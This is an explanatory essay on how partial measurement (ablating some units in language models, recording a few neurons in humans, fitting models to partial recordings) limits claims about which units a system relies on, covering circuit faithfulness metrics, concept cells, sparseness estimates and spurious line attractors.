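# Whether partial sampling of components can identify the internal units a model relies on

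## What does it mean for a model to rely on a unit?

A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a program built from many simple parts that each take in numbers and pass other numbers on. The design was originally based on a rough analogy with the brain. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the parts until the network does its task well, but nobody assigns a job to any particular part. Researchers therefore have to look inside the trained network to find out how it does something. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this for artificial networks, and a large part of neuroscience attempts it for brains.

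Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both work mostly from partial evidence. Electrodes reach a tiny fraction of a brain's billions of neurons, and a study of a language model may disable only one kind of part. They still name the parts that produce a behaviour, or write that the model "relies on" them. Whether their evidence supports these claims depends on what they mean by "relies on", which can mean several things.

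### Units and codes

A unit is any internal part that a researcher can measure or change separately. Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes this list as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. The attention heads in a layer move information between positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and compresses the result. An MLP neuron is one entry of the longer list, just after the nonlinear function is applied.

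Researchers can also construct units that the architecture does not contain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large set, and each direction is called an SAE feature. The reconstruction is imperfect, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that its autoencoders left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. The choice between neurons and features can determine whether a computation looks concentrated or spread out, so researchers need to specify which kind of unit they mean.

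A population's code is the way its units represent things. In a local code, one unit or a few dedicated units represent a single item. In a sparse code, a small fraction of the units respond to any item, and a unit may respond to several items. A distributed code represents an item by a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in representing many items. A coarse code is a distributed code whose units each respond so broadly that only their combination identifies the item. Usage of this last term varies, and *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) applies "coarse coding" to sparse distributed codes in general.

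The table gives a toy version of each code. Each cell lists the activity of units 1 to 4 in order. A 0 means no response and a 1 means a response, except in the last column, where 1 means a weak response and 2 a strong one.

| Item | Local | Sparse | Distributed | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 2 2 1 1 |
| B | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 2 2 1 |
| C | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 2 2 |
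| D | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 2 1 1 2 |

Unit 2 responds only to B in both the local and the sparse columns, so someone who measured only unit 2 could not tell which code it belonged to. The example shows this problem even though four units are too few for a properly sparse code.

The codes also differ in how well they tolerate damage. Silencing unit 1 leaves item A with no active unit in the local column, but the four patterns in the distributed column still differ from one another. In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák accordingly rates the fault tolerance of local codes as "none" and that of dense codes, in which about half the units are active at once, as very high. The "none" rating applies when a local code has one unit per item. Foldiak and Endres point out that a local code may devote a small set of neurons to each item, and such a set could lose a neuron without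 losing the item. An item's survival after the loss of one unit is therefore weak evidence that the code is distributed.

Capacity is a reason to expect large systems to use something other than a local code. With N on-off units, a local code can represent at most N items, while a dense code has 2^N patterns available. For four units that is 4 against 16, and the gap widens quickly as N grows.

### Recording and intervening

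Recording means observing a unit's activity without changing it. It can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A common technique is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activity. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the ripples. A good enough instrument might recover the word, even though the pond doesn't use it for anything.

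To show that a model uses a unit, a researcher has to intervene on it. Ablation replaces the unit's activity with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and the researcher checks how the output changes. Patching copies the unit's activity from a run on a chosen input into the current run. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activity, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activity with the stored value. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that the model uses to answer.

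Intervening on each unit separately takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of thousands of units, so many studies estimate the effects instead. Such an estimate is called an attribution. The simplest form multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activity by the change in activity that ablation would cause. Marks and colleagues note that two forward passes and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every unit at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the unit's activity, which may not be true, and they found that it was too low for some of the earliest parts of their model.

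### Ablation relative to what?

To ablate a unit, the experimenter has to choose a number to replace its output, because the later layers still need an input there.

Suppose a unit's activity is 10 on every sentence in a test set, and training has adapted the later layers to that constant. Setting the unit to zero may ruin the output, while setting it to its average, which is also 10, changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the model relies on the unit's constant level but does not use the unit to tell these sentences apart. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues more generally that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component.

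Using an average also requires choosing what to average over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Every sentence of this type repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would still carry the information that a name was repeated, and a head that only signals the repetition would look useless. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names.

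Replacing a unit's value with an average can still reveal information about the input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the example of averages computed separately for each token position. Only the longest prompt in the dataset reaches the last position, so the "average" there is that prompt's own value and identifies it. The paper's alternative, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance. None of these replacements is the single correct one, because an ablation effect is always a comparison between what the unit did and what the experimenter put in its place.

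### Necessary, sufficient and the scores in between

A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything else. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical, parallel routes to the answer. Each route is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the model instead needs two stages in series to reach the answer, each stage is necessary but not sufficient.

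Researchers usually apply these tests to a circuit, a set of units, with their connections, that they believe to produce the behaviour. The results are a matter of degree, so they need a scale. A common starting point is the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Write m(M) for the average margin of the full model, m(∅) for the margin with everything ablated, m(C) for the margin with only the circuit C left intact, and m(M∖C) for the margin with only the circuit ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, following Marks and colleagues, then define:

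faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The best possible faithfulness is 1, and the best possible completeness score is 0. Suppose a full model has a margin of 4, which falls to 0 when everything is ablated. The circuit alone has a margin of 3.6, and the model without the circuit has a margin of 0.4. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the completeness score is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Most people would accept a circuit with these scores as a good one.

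The two scores add up to 1 in this example because the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the model are additive. When they are not, one score cannot be inferred from the other. If the circuit is one of two parallel routes, its faithfulness is a perfect 1, but its completeness score is also 1, the worst value. If it is one of two stages in series, both scores are 0, so its completeness is perfect even though the circuit cannot do the task on its own. A study that reports only one score does not show which of these situations applies.

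Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Choose any subset K of the circuit, ablate it both in the isolated circuit and in the full model, and compare:

incompleteness = |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

This should be close to 0 for every K. When K is empty, the formula gives the gap between the circuit and the model, which faithfulness measures (0.4 in the example). When K is the whole circuit, it gives the gap between the fully ablated model and the model without the circuit, which the completeness score measures (again 0.4). A circuit can do well on both scores and still have a large gap when K is only part of the circuit. For example, if ablating half of the circuit takes the isolated circuit down to 0.5 but leaves the full model at 3.5, the gap of 3 means that something outside the circuit can compensate for the missing half.

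The vocabulary is not standard, so comparing papers takes care. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for measures on which a high value is usually good. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), faithfulness is a distance between two probability distributions, so 0 is best. Perfect scores are uncommon on any scale. Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

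### What a study samples

Most obviously, a study can sample units. Wang and colleagues searched the attention heads of GPT-2 small and found a circuit of 26 heads that kept 87% of the model's margin of 3.56. They left the MLPs intact, so their result concerns what a few heads can do when every MLP is working.

A study also samples inputs, and a unit may contribute to a behaviour on only some of the inputs that produce it. Marks and colleagues observed that early-layer units tend to handle specific words, so a unit that handles a word missing from the sample will appear to do nothing. For this reason, they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, then tried sentences in which both names occurred twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences, and some heads in the circuit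 behaved in ways the earlier analysis did not cover. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting coverage, the fraction of prompts on which ablating the chosen units has an effect above some threshold.

A study that ablates every unit in a model one at a time still tests almost none of the possible combinations, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Ablating units together can have a different effect from ablating them singly. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the task well in every case except the first layer's. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first together, it could not do the task. Conversely, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that removing any single component may break a circuit while removing several together leaves it valid. This would happen if one unit added 3 to the margin and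 another subtracted 3, because removing both would leave the margin unchanged.

How combinations are sampled matters as well as how many are sampled. Wang and colleagues computed incompleteness for ten random subsets of their circuit and for each functional class of heads. Every gap was small, so the circuit looked complete. They then built subsets one unit at a time, at each step adding the unit that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full margin.

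### Three claims

"This unit matters" is the most modest claim that researchers make from such evidence, and a partial sample can support it. The claim requires only one set of inputs and one reasonable replacement value for which ablating the unit changes the behaviour. Later findings about other units won't remove that effect, though they may change the account of what the unit does. The experimenter does have to rule out that any damage of the same size would have had the same effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this for sets of connections by comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of identical size, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. A result like this shows that the chosen parts matter more than arbitrary ones, but leaves open whether others matter too.

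"Only these units matter" is a claim about every other unit in the model. Testing it doesn't require measuring each of the others separately, because the experimenter can ablate them all at once, as the faithfulness test does. But the ablated set must include all of them. If the MLPs were left intact, the most that follows is "among the attention heads, only these matter". The faithfulness test can also miss a parallel route outside the circuit, because such a route doesn't change the faithfulness score. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, whereas one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique, but it says completeness is hard to test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also uses the comparison over subsets to assess completeness. Supporting an "only" claim takes high faithfulness, a low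 completeness score and at least a serious search for subsets whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently.

The claim that no single unit produces a behaviour usually leads to the conclusion that the behaviour is distributed, and it requires the strongest assumptions about what was not measured. Suppose that five units out of 1,000 are dedicated to a concept and a study tests 100 at random. The chance of missing all five is about 0.9^5, or 59%, so the study is more likely than not to find none of them. Even if the study tests all 1,000, a dedicated unit may show no effect because the inputs did not involve the concept, or because another unit compensated for its loss. A search through MLP neurons also does not test whether a single SAE feature is responsible for the behaviour.

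### Normal use and use after damage

"Relies on" has another ambiguity that would remain even if a study measured everything. Suppose a model has a margin of 4. Ablating unit B alone leaves the margin at 4, ablating unit A alone lowers it to 3.8, and ablating both lowers it to 0.5. B therefore has no effect in the intact model but an effect of 3.3 once A is gone. This makes B a backup unit, like those Wang and colleagues found among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. The interaction between A and B is the effect of ablating them together minus the sum of their separate effects, or 3.5 − 0.2 = 3.3.

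A may supply nearly the whole answer in every normal run, even though its ablation effect is only 0.2, because B makes up the loss as soon as A is removed. It would therefore be misleading to say that the intact model hardly relies on A, or that it relies on B. Ablation measures the behavior of the damaged network, including any changes in how the remaining units behave.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, avoids part of this problem. It changes a head's activity only along chosen paths. If those are the paths that reach the output without passing through another attention head, the other heads behave as they do in the normal run and cannot compensate. Which of the two measurements a researcher needs depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to explain how the model reached an answer needs the contribution in the normal run and can ignore B. But B matters as much as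 A if the aim is to remove an ability by deleting units.

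## Can recordings from a few neurons show how a concept is coded?

Researchers can't ablate neurons one by one in a living person to see which ideas disappear. Most of what they know about how single human neurons represent people and places comes from recordings. These cover a few dozen neurons at a time, out of roughly a billion in the region being recorded. Researchers have long used them to argue about whether the brain has neurons dedicated to single concepts.

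### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The recordings come from people with epilepsy that drugs fail to control. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and researchers add fine wires that pick up the spikes of individual neurons. Many of these wires end in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure. In a screening session of about half an hour, the patient looks at around 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, each shown six times for one second. If a neuron responds to one of them, the researchers later show the patient other pictures of the same person or thing.

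*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes highly selective neurons. The best-known one fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Researchers later found that such neurons also respond to a person's written or spoken name, and now call them concept cells.

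The recording doesn't show whether this neuron stands only for Jennifer Aniston. If it did, it would be a grandmother cell, the nickname for a hypothetical neuron that responds to one particular person or thing, such as your grandmother. The patient saw only about 100 pictures, while an adult may recognise 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, and nobody knows how the neuron would have responded to the rest.

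Many neurons must respond to Aniston, because if only one in a billion did, a session that recorded 42 neurons would have had about a 4 in 100 million chance of including it. It is harder to work out how many other things each of those neurons responds to.

### What 100 pictures say about one neuron

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) approached this problem with statistics. It treated each neuron as either responding to a picture or not, and defined *a* as the fraction of all the things the patient knows that would make the neuron respond. If a patient knows 20,000 objects, a grandmother cell, which responds to only one of them, would have *a* = 1/20,000, or 0.005%. A neuron in a fully distributed code would respond to half of them.

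They began with a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any data they took every value of *a* between 0 and 1 to be equally likely. If the neuron then responds to s out of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives this probability density for *a*:

f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. For a neuron that responds to none of 100 pictures, the density is 101 × (1 − a)^100, and the probability that *a* is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^101, which reaches 95% at x = 2.9%. A neuron that responds to none of the 100 pictures could still respond to about 580 of the patient's 20,000 objects. For a neuron that responds to exactly one picture, the most likely value of *a* is 1%, or 200 objects, and the 95% limit is 4.6%, or about 920 objects.

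The prior strongly influences this result. It gives a probability of only 0.005% to *a* being as small as 1/20,000, and seeing no response to 100 pictures raises that to only 0.5%. The calculation makes a grandmother cell look very unlikely mostly because the prior already did. One neuron and 100 pictures don't provide enough information to tell whether the neuron is a grandmother cell.

### Pooling the neurons

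Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. (A unit is a set of spikes that appears to come from one neuron, although it sometimes includes spikes from several.) For each session, they counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that excited at least one unit, then calculated how well each value of *a* explained those counts. A response had to exceed the unit's baseline by five standard deviations. Averaged over sessions, the distribution for *a* peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. Lowering the threshold to three standard deviations raised the mean to 1.2%.

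They concluded that *a* probably lies between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to 50–150 of the 10,000–30,000 objects that an adult recognises, and each object would activate about 5 million of the region's billion neurons. This is a sparse code, and a long way from a neuron for every object. (Rey and colleagues later cited the same analysis for a figure of under a million neurons per concept, which is below the 2 to 5 million in the original.)

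The estimate assumes that all the recorded neurons share the same *a*, respond independently of one another to any given picture, and help to represent objects. Waydo and colleagues discuss the possibility that the neurons instead signal whether something is familiar or recent. In that case, the memory system might be tracking only a few hundred items, and a neuron with *a* = 0.54% would respond to one or a few of them. The code would then look close to local, even with the same recordings.

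Some of the known biases have the opposite effect and raise the estimate of *a*. The researchers chose pictures that the patients knew well, which probably produced more responses than unfamiliar pictures would have. The electrodes also missed neurons that stayed silent throughout the session. For these reasons, Waydo and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on *a*.

### A check that only half succeeds

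They also tested the estimate against what a typical session looked like. With *a* = 0.54%, 42 units and 88 pictures, the expected counts are:

responsive units = 42 × [1 − (1 − 0.0054)^88] = 42 × 0.379 = 15.9

pictures that excite a unit = 88 × [1 − (1 − 0.0054)^42] = 88 × 0.203 = 17.9

The sessions averaged 7.9 responsive units and 16.4 pictures. The number of pictures agrees well with the formula, but the number of responsive units is half what it should be. Waydo and colleagues considered the overall agreement very good, given that sessions varied in size, but this variation can't explain the shortfall. The smallest session used 57 pictures, and even if every session had been that small, the formula would still give about 11 responsive units.

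The model gets the average response rate about right but spreads the responses over too many units. It predicts 42 × 88 × 0.0054, or about 20 responses per session. The recordings contained at least that many, since 16.4 pictures excited a unit and about 3.6 of those excited two or more. But in the model the 20 responses come from 16 units, at 1.3 each, while in the recordings they came from only 8 units, at 2.5 each. Some units respond much more readily than others, but the model gives every unit the same *a*.

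Choosing a different *a* doesn't help. Collins and Jin's *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* shows that *a* = 0.23% gives 7.7 responsive units, very close to the recordings, but then only 8.1 pictures excite a unit instead of 16.4.

### Two populations of neurons

Collins and Jin propose that the recordings mix two populations with very different values of *a*. They used counts published in 2005 for 993 units, each tested on an average of 94 pictures. Of these units, 51 responded to exactly one picture and 81 responded to two or more. A single population with *a* = 0.54% should have produced 305 units that responded to exactly one picture and 92 that responded to two or more.

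Collins and Jin started with the 81 units that responded more than once. A population making up 4.6% of the neurons would explain these if each neuron responded to about 4% of pictures. But that population should produce only about 8 units with exactly one response, and there were 51. They attribute the other 43 to a second population, the remaining 95% of neurons, each of which responds to about one picture in 4,400.

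This fit was bound to succeed because it has three adjustable quantities and only three numbers to match. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) properly tested the idea on later recordings that listed how many units gave zero, one, two or more responses. The table shows the 1,194 units from the hippocampus, tested with an average of 97 pictures. The expected counts are calculated from the rounded values in the paper. In the one-population model, *a* is 0.26% for every neuron. In the two-population model, it is 2.6% for 6% of the neurons and 0.1% for the other 94%.

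| Pictures that excited the unit | Units recorded | Expected, one population | Expected, two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

The one-population model fits the hippocampal data very poorly, but the two-population model fits them well. It also fits data from the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input. It does less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex, where many neurons respond to scenes in general.

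The data show that a few neurons respond to several per cent of the pictures, while a much larger number respond far more rarely. The good fit doesn't mean that there are exactly two kinds of neuron. Magyar and Collins point out that several populations with similar values of *a* would produce nearly the same counts as one. They also suggest that a neuron's population may depend on the type of stimulus, so a neuron that almost never responds to famous people might respond often to musical tunes.

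All of these analyses treat a neuron as either on or off, which discards weak responses. Another common measure of sparseness uses the whole range of firing rates, dividing the square of the average rate by the average squared rate. Researchers who applied it to the monkey hippocampus got values around 0.34. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes a second for one picture in 1,000, and 0 or 2 spikes a second equally often for the rest. If only the 20-spike response counts as on, the neuron's sparseness is 0.1%, but the second measure gives 0.43. Magyar and Collins argue that the weak responses dominate this measure, and that the strong ones are what other neurons could easily read. That is reasonable for neurons that are normally quiet, though it assumes the weak responses aren't carrying part of the code.

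### Why the same recordings support both readings

In the two-population fit for the hippocampus, the average *a* across neurons is 0.06 × 2.6% + 0.94 × 0.1% = 0.25%. The one-population fit gives 0.26%. Both fits therefore give nearly the same number of neurons responding to a given picture, about 2.5 million if all billion neurons in the region behave like the recorded ones.

The one-population and two-population models differ in how many objects an individual neuron responds to. If a person knows 20,000 objects, every neuron in the one-population model responds to about 50 of them. In the two-population model, most neurons respond to about 20 and a small minority respond to about 520, so hardly any neuron responds to close to the average number. The claim that each neuron responds to 50–150 objects depends heavily on assuming that all neurons share the same *a*, but the claim that millions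 of neurons respond to each object does not.

The mismatch between 15.9 and 7.9 is good evidence against a shared *a*, and so against treating 50–150 as typical of the neurons in the region. But it doesn't show that any of them are grandmother cells, because 20 objects per neuron is still far more than one. Reducing that estimate to one would require further assumptions about unrecorded neurons and untested concepts.

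### The neurons that electrodes miss

Recordings are biased towards neurons that respond readily. In the two-population fit, these neurons make up 6% of the total but about 39% of those that responded to anything. A study that reported only its responsive neurons would make this small group look far more important than it is. Collins and Jin use this bias to reinterpret an older study of monkeys, which tested neurons with 20 faces and found 14 that responded to faces. Other researchers had taken that result as evidence for a distributed code. Collins and Jin's model predicts that about two of the 14 should be highly selective, and two were. They warn against reading much into the exact match, since the species and methods differed. Still, it shows that such a result could occur even if the large majority of neurons were highly selective.

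Some neurons never appear in the data because they produce no detectable spikes during the session. The units in the zero row of the table did spike, but never enough to count as a response. Very quiet neurons are also easy to miss, because a wire picks up several neurons at once and software has to separate their spikes by shape. Rey and colleagues describe a wire that recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 1% came from a neuron that responded selectively to the Taj Mahal, and the response was invisible until the software separated out that neuron's spikes.

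The number of silent neurons could be large. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 to 140 neurons within range of an electrode in the hippocampus, of which researchers usually identify one to five. Collins and Jin use this to estimate that 30 times as many neurons were in range as the recordings detected. If the silent ones belong to the highly selective population, each neuron in that population responds to only about one picture in 100,000. That would be consistent with 100,000 concepts, each coded by its own group of neurons. Magyar and Collins are more cautious and suggest that the ratio of neurons in range to neurons detected could be as high as ten.

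But this argument depends on an uncertain assumption. A silent neuron might respond to a picture of someone who wasn't in the set, or it may do something unrelated to recognising objects, and a recording with no spikes can't show which. Waydo and colleagues note that up to two-thirds of the hippocampal cells that researchers isolate in anaesthetised rats may be silent during behaviour, for reasons that are unclear.

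The number of concepts that a person has is just as uncertain. Magyar and Collins relate it to *a* like this:

a = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total concepts

After they corrected for units that contain two neurons, their value of *a* for the selective population in the hippocampus was 0.06%. The product in the brackets is then 12 with 20,000 concepts and 600 with a million, which they consider plausible once individual memories count as concepts. If there are ten times as many neurons as the electrodes detected, these products fall to 1.2 and 60, although the recordings are the same in all four cases.

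Different factors can also give the same product. A value of 12 could mean that each neuron represents 12 concepts and only one concept is active at a time, or that each neuron represents one concept and a picture of Aniston brings 12 related concepts to mind. Magyar and Collins conclude that even their small *a* is much too large for a strictly local code if people have hundreds of thousands of concepts. Their conclusion is more guarded than that of the earlier paper, which Collins also co-wrote and which found strong quantitative agreement with grandmother cells.

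Showing more pictures would settle part of this. Collins and Jin calculate that with 500 pictures the two populations should separate visibly. Neurons in one would give around 20 responses each, while those in the other would almost always give zero or one. Screening would take about two and a half hours at the usual pace. Showing directly that a particular neuron responds to only one concept would take thousands of pictures, so everyone in this debate relies on statistics.

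### What counts as a grandmother cell?

People in this debate also mean different things by "grandmother cell". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT. In his story, a surgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's memory of his mother, then moves on to grandmothers. Barwich argues that the term never acquired a precise scientific meaning. It was unclear whether such a cell would respond to *my* grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it would respond only to the sight of her or also to her voice.

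An earlier paper by Asim Roy, *An extension of the localist representation theory*, collects several definitions of a grandmother cell, and the same neuron can meet some of them but not others. Charles Gross defines it as a cell that responds only to a single percept or concept. Jeffrey Bowers adds that the cell must not directly contribute to representing anything else. Horace Barlow describes a high-level neuron that is selective for some things and unaffected by changes in others, but he doesn't require it to respond to one thing alone. A neuron that fires to any picture of Aniston, and occasionally to something else, could satisfy Barlow's definition but not Bowers's. Collins and Jin allow a whole group of neurons to share one concept, so the existence of millions of Aniston neurons is consistent with their definition.

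Roy (2020), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, a commentary with the same title as Barwich's article, argues that concept cells are grandmother cells. His main argument is that a single neuron's activity in a population code has, by definition, no meaning of its own. Because concept cells do have a meaning, he concludes that they can't be part of a population code, even a sparse one.

This argument leaves out the cases in between. Suppose a neuron responds to Aniston and to 19 unrelated people. Its firing is informative because it narrows 20,000 possibilities to 20, but other neurons are needed to identify which of the 20 it is. Magyar and Collins describe a code like this, in which each concept has its own small set of neurons and each neuron can belong to several sets. The neurons don't represent features such as hair colour. With only 100 pictures, this code looks much the same as a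 local one.

A neuron that responds to two people may still represent only one concept. The Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in the television series *Friends*. If the neuron represents Aniston, Kudrow counts as a second concept, but it might instead represent a single memory of the show that includes them both. Yet *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the neuron did not respond when Aniston appeared next to her former husband, Brad Pitt. Counting the concepts a neuron represents requires knowing what those concepts are, and its responses don't fully determine that.

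### Later recordings

More recent recordings have mostly shifted the argument to what the neurons respond to. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) review these recordings in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* and defend the view that partially overlapping groups of neurons represent different concepts, with the overlaps reflecting associations from personal experience. Quian Quiroga led the 2005 study, so the review presents one side of the argument.

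In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed that some of these neurons respond to visual features that similar-looking faces share. If that is right, a neuron that fires to two actresses may be responding to their resemblance rather than to a concept. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that Cao and colleagues showed each picture only once and used a threshold of two standard deviations, which could let in many false positives. They add that the neurons took 438 milliseconds to respond, which they consider too slow for visual perception. The first objection is strong, because Waydo and colleagues' estimates changed so much between thresholds of five and three. The delay is less decisive, because a late response could still depend on what a face looks like.

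Other researchers have reported neurons that appear to represent whole episodes, such as meeting a certain person in a certain place. These would fit the idea that a neuron represents one memory rather than one person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that those studies compared only one trial of forming the memory with one trial of recalling it, and didn't test memories that share a person. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested such memories with more trials in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. According to the review, they found no sign that the neurons combine a person with a context.

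These neurons can learn, which causes more trouble for the statistics than any other finding. When researchers paired a picture that excited a neuron with one that didn't, some neurons began to respond to both within hours. A neuron that responds only to Aniston one day may also respond to the Eiffel Tower the next, if the patient has seen the two together in between. But every estimate of *a* treats it as fixed for the length of a recording, and converting *a* into a number of concepts per neuron treats the set of concepts as fixed too.

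## Can a partial recording reveal the mechanism behind the activity?

Neuroscientists recorded concept cells to learn what each neuron responds to. They also use recordings to study how a group of neurons produces its activity, for example how it keeps a number in memory after the input stops. To do this, they often build an artificial copy of the recorded neurons and study the copy.

The copy is usually a recurrent network, in which units send signals back to one another, so the activity at one moment affects the activity at the next. Researchers adjust the connections until the network reproduces the recording. They then work out mathematically which patterns of activity last, which fade and which repeat, and attribute the same mechanism to the brain. That last step assumes that two networks share a mechanism if their recorded neurons behave alike.

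Researchers can check this assumption in a simulation, where, unlike in a brain, they can know the mechanism in advance. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) built "teacher" networks whose mechanisms they knew. They recorded a small fraction of each teacher's neurons, fitted a "student" network to the recording, and compared the student's mechanism with the teacher's.

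### Two ways to hold a number

Their main example is an integrator, a circuit that adds up its input over time and holds the running total. Both of their integrators obey the same equation:

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

Here z lists the activity of the D neurons, J contains the strengths of the connections between them, u is the input and b sets how strongly the input reaches each neuron. The −z term is a leak, which makes a neuron's activity decay in about τ without input. The network can hold information for much longer than τ only through its connections.

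A line attractor is a network that uses feedback to hold a value. Its activity can rest at any point along a line, and each point represents a different value. In the simplest version, each of the D neurons excites every other neuron with strength 1/(D − 1). If every neuron has an activity of 1, each receives a total input of 1 from the others, which replaces what it loses through the leak. Input also balances the leak when every neuron has an activity of 2 or 0.3, so the network can hold any of these values.

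More generally, the connections return some patterns of activity in the same proportions, multiplied by a factor λ, called an eigenvalue of J. When λ is a real number below 1, the pattern fades with a timescale of τ/(1 − λ). This is τ for λ = 0, 10τ for λ = 0.9 and 1,000τ for λ = 0.999. At λ = 1, the pattern lasts forever. A line attractor has one eigenvalue at or very near 1 and all the others well below it. Its weakness is that the connections must be tuned very precisely.

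A feedforward chain has no such feedback. Each stage passes its activity to the next, and its own activity then decays. If a pulse enters the first stage, most of the activity is around the tenth or eleventh stage after 10τ, but the total across all the stages hardly changes until the pulse reaches the end of the chain, after roughly Dτ. Every eigenvalue is 0, so no pattern of activity sustains itself. A stage can be a single neuron or a pattern spread over the whole population. If the stages are patterns of this kind, the network is called *functionally* feedforward, and no chain is visible in the wiring between individual neurons.

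### What the student learned

Qian and colleagues gave each teacher 500 neurons and recorded 25 of them (5%) for 50τ. They added shortcuts from every stage of the chain to its last stage so that most of the chain's activity would lie in a few dimensions, as it does in the line attractor. The student was a linear model that had to reproduce the activity of the 25 neurons by combining five hidden variables. The fitting procedure also received the exact input signal, which an experimenter would rarely have.

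Qian and colleagues compared the mechanisms using a "line attractor score" from earlier work on mice. The score is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest timescales in the network. Researchers have taken a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. The teachers' scores in the table follow from the eigenvalues that Qian and colleagues chose.

| | Line attractor | Feedforward chain |
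|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue in the teacher | 0.999 | 0 |
| Second-largest | 0.2 | 0 |
| Longest timescale in the teacher | 1,000τ | τ |
| Teacher's score | 9.6 | 0 |
| Student's fit to the recording | Excellent | Excellent |
| Student's score | Above 6 | Above 6 |

The student recovered the line attractor but underestimated the longest timescale. For the chain, it produced a spurious attractor, a line attractor that didn't exist in the chain itself, and the quality of the fit did not reveal the error.

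The student's size explains much of the error. A chain of five stages can hold a value for only about 5τ, so a network with five variables can't reproduce the long memory of a 500-stage chain by passing activity along, and needs strong feedback instead.

### A chain seen through one neuron

A simpler case shows how the missing neurons produce this feedback. Suppose each stage of the chain is one neuron, random noise drives every neuron, and the researcher records only the last neuron for a very long time. Its activity changes slowly because it receives signals that have built up over hundreds of earlier stages. The student doesn't include the neuron that supplies this input. But that neuron's activity is very similar to the last neuron's, so the student can predict the missing input from the last neuron's own activity. It therefore learns a connection from the last neuron to itself. In slides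 for a talk on the paper, Qian and colleagues call this a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a neuron's synapse onto itself).

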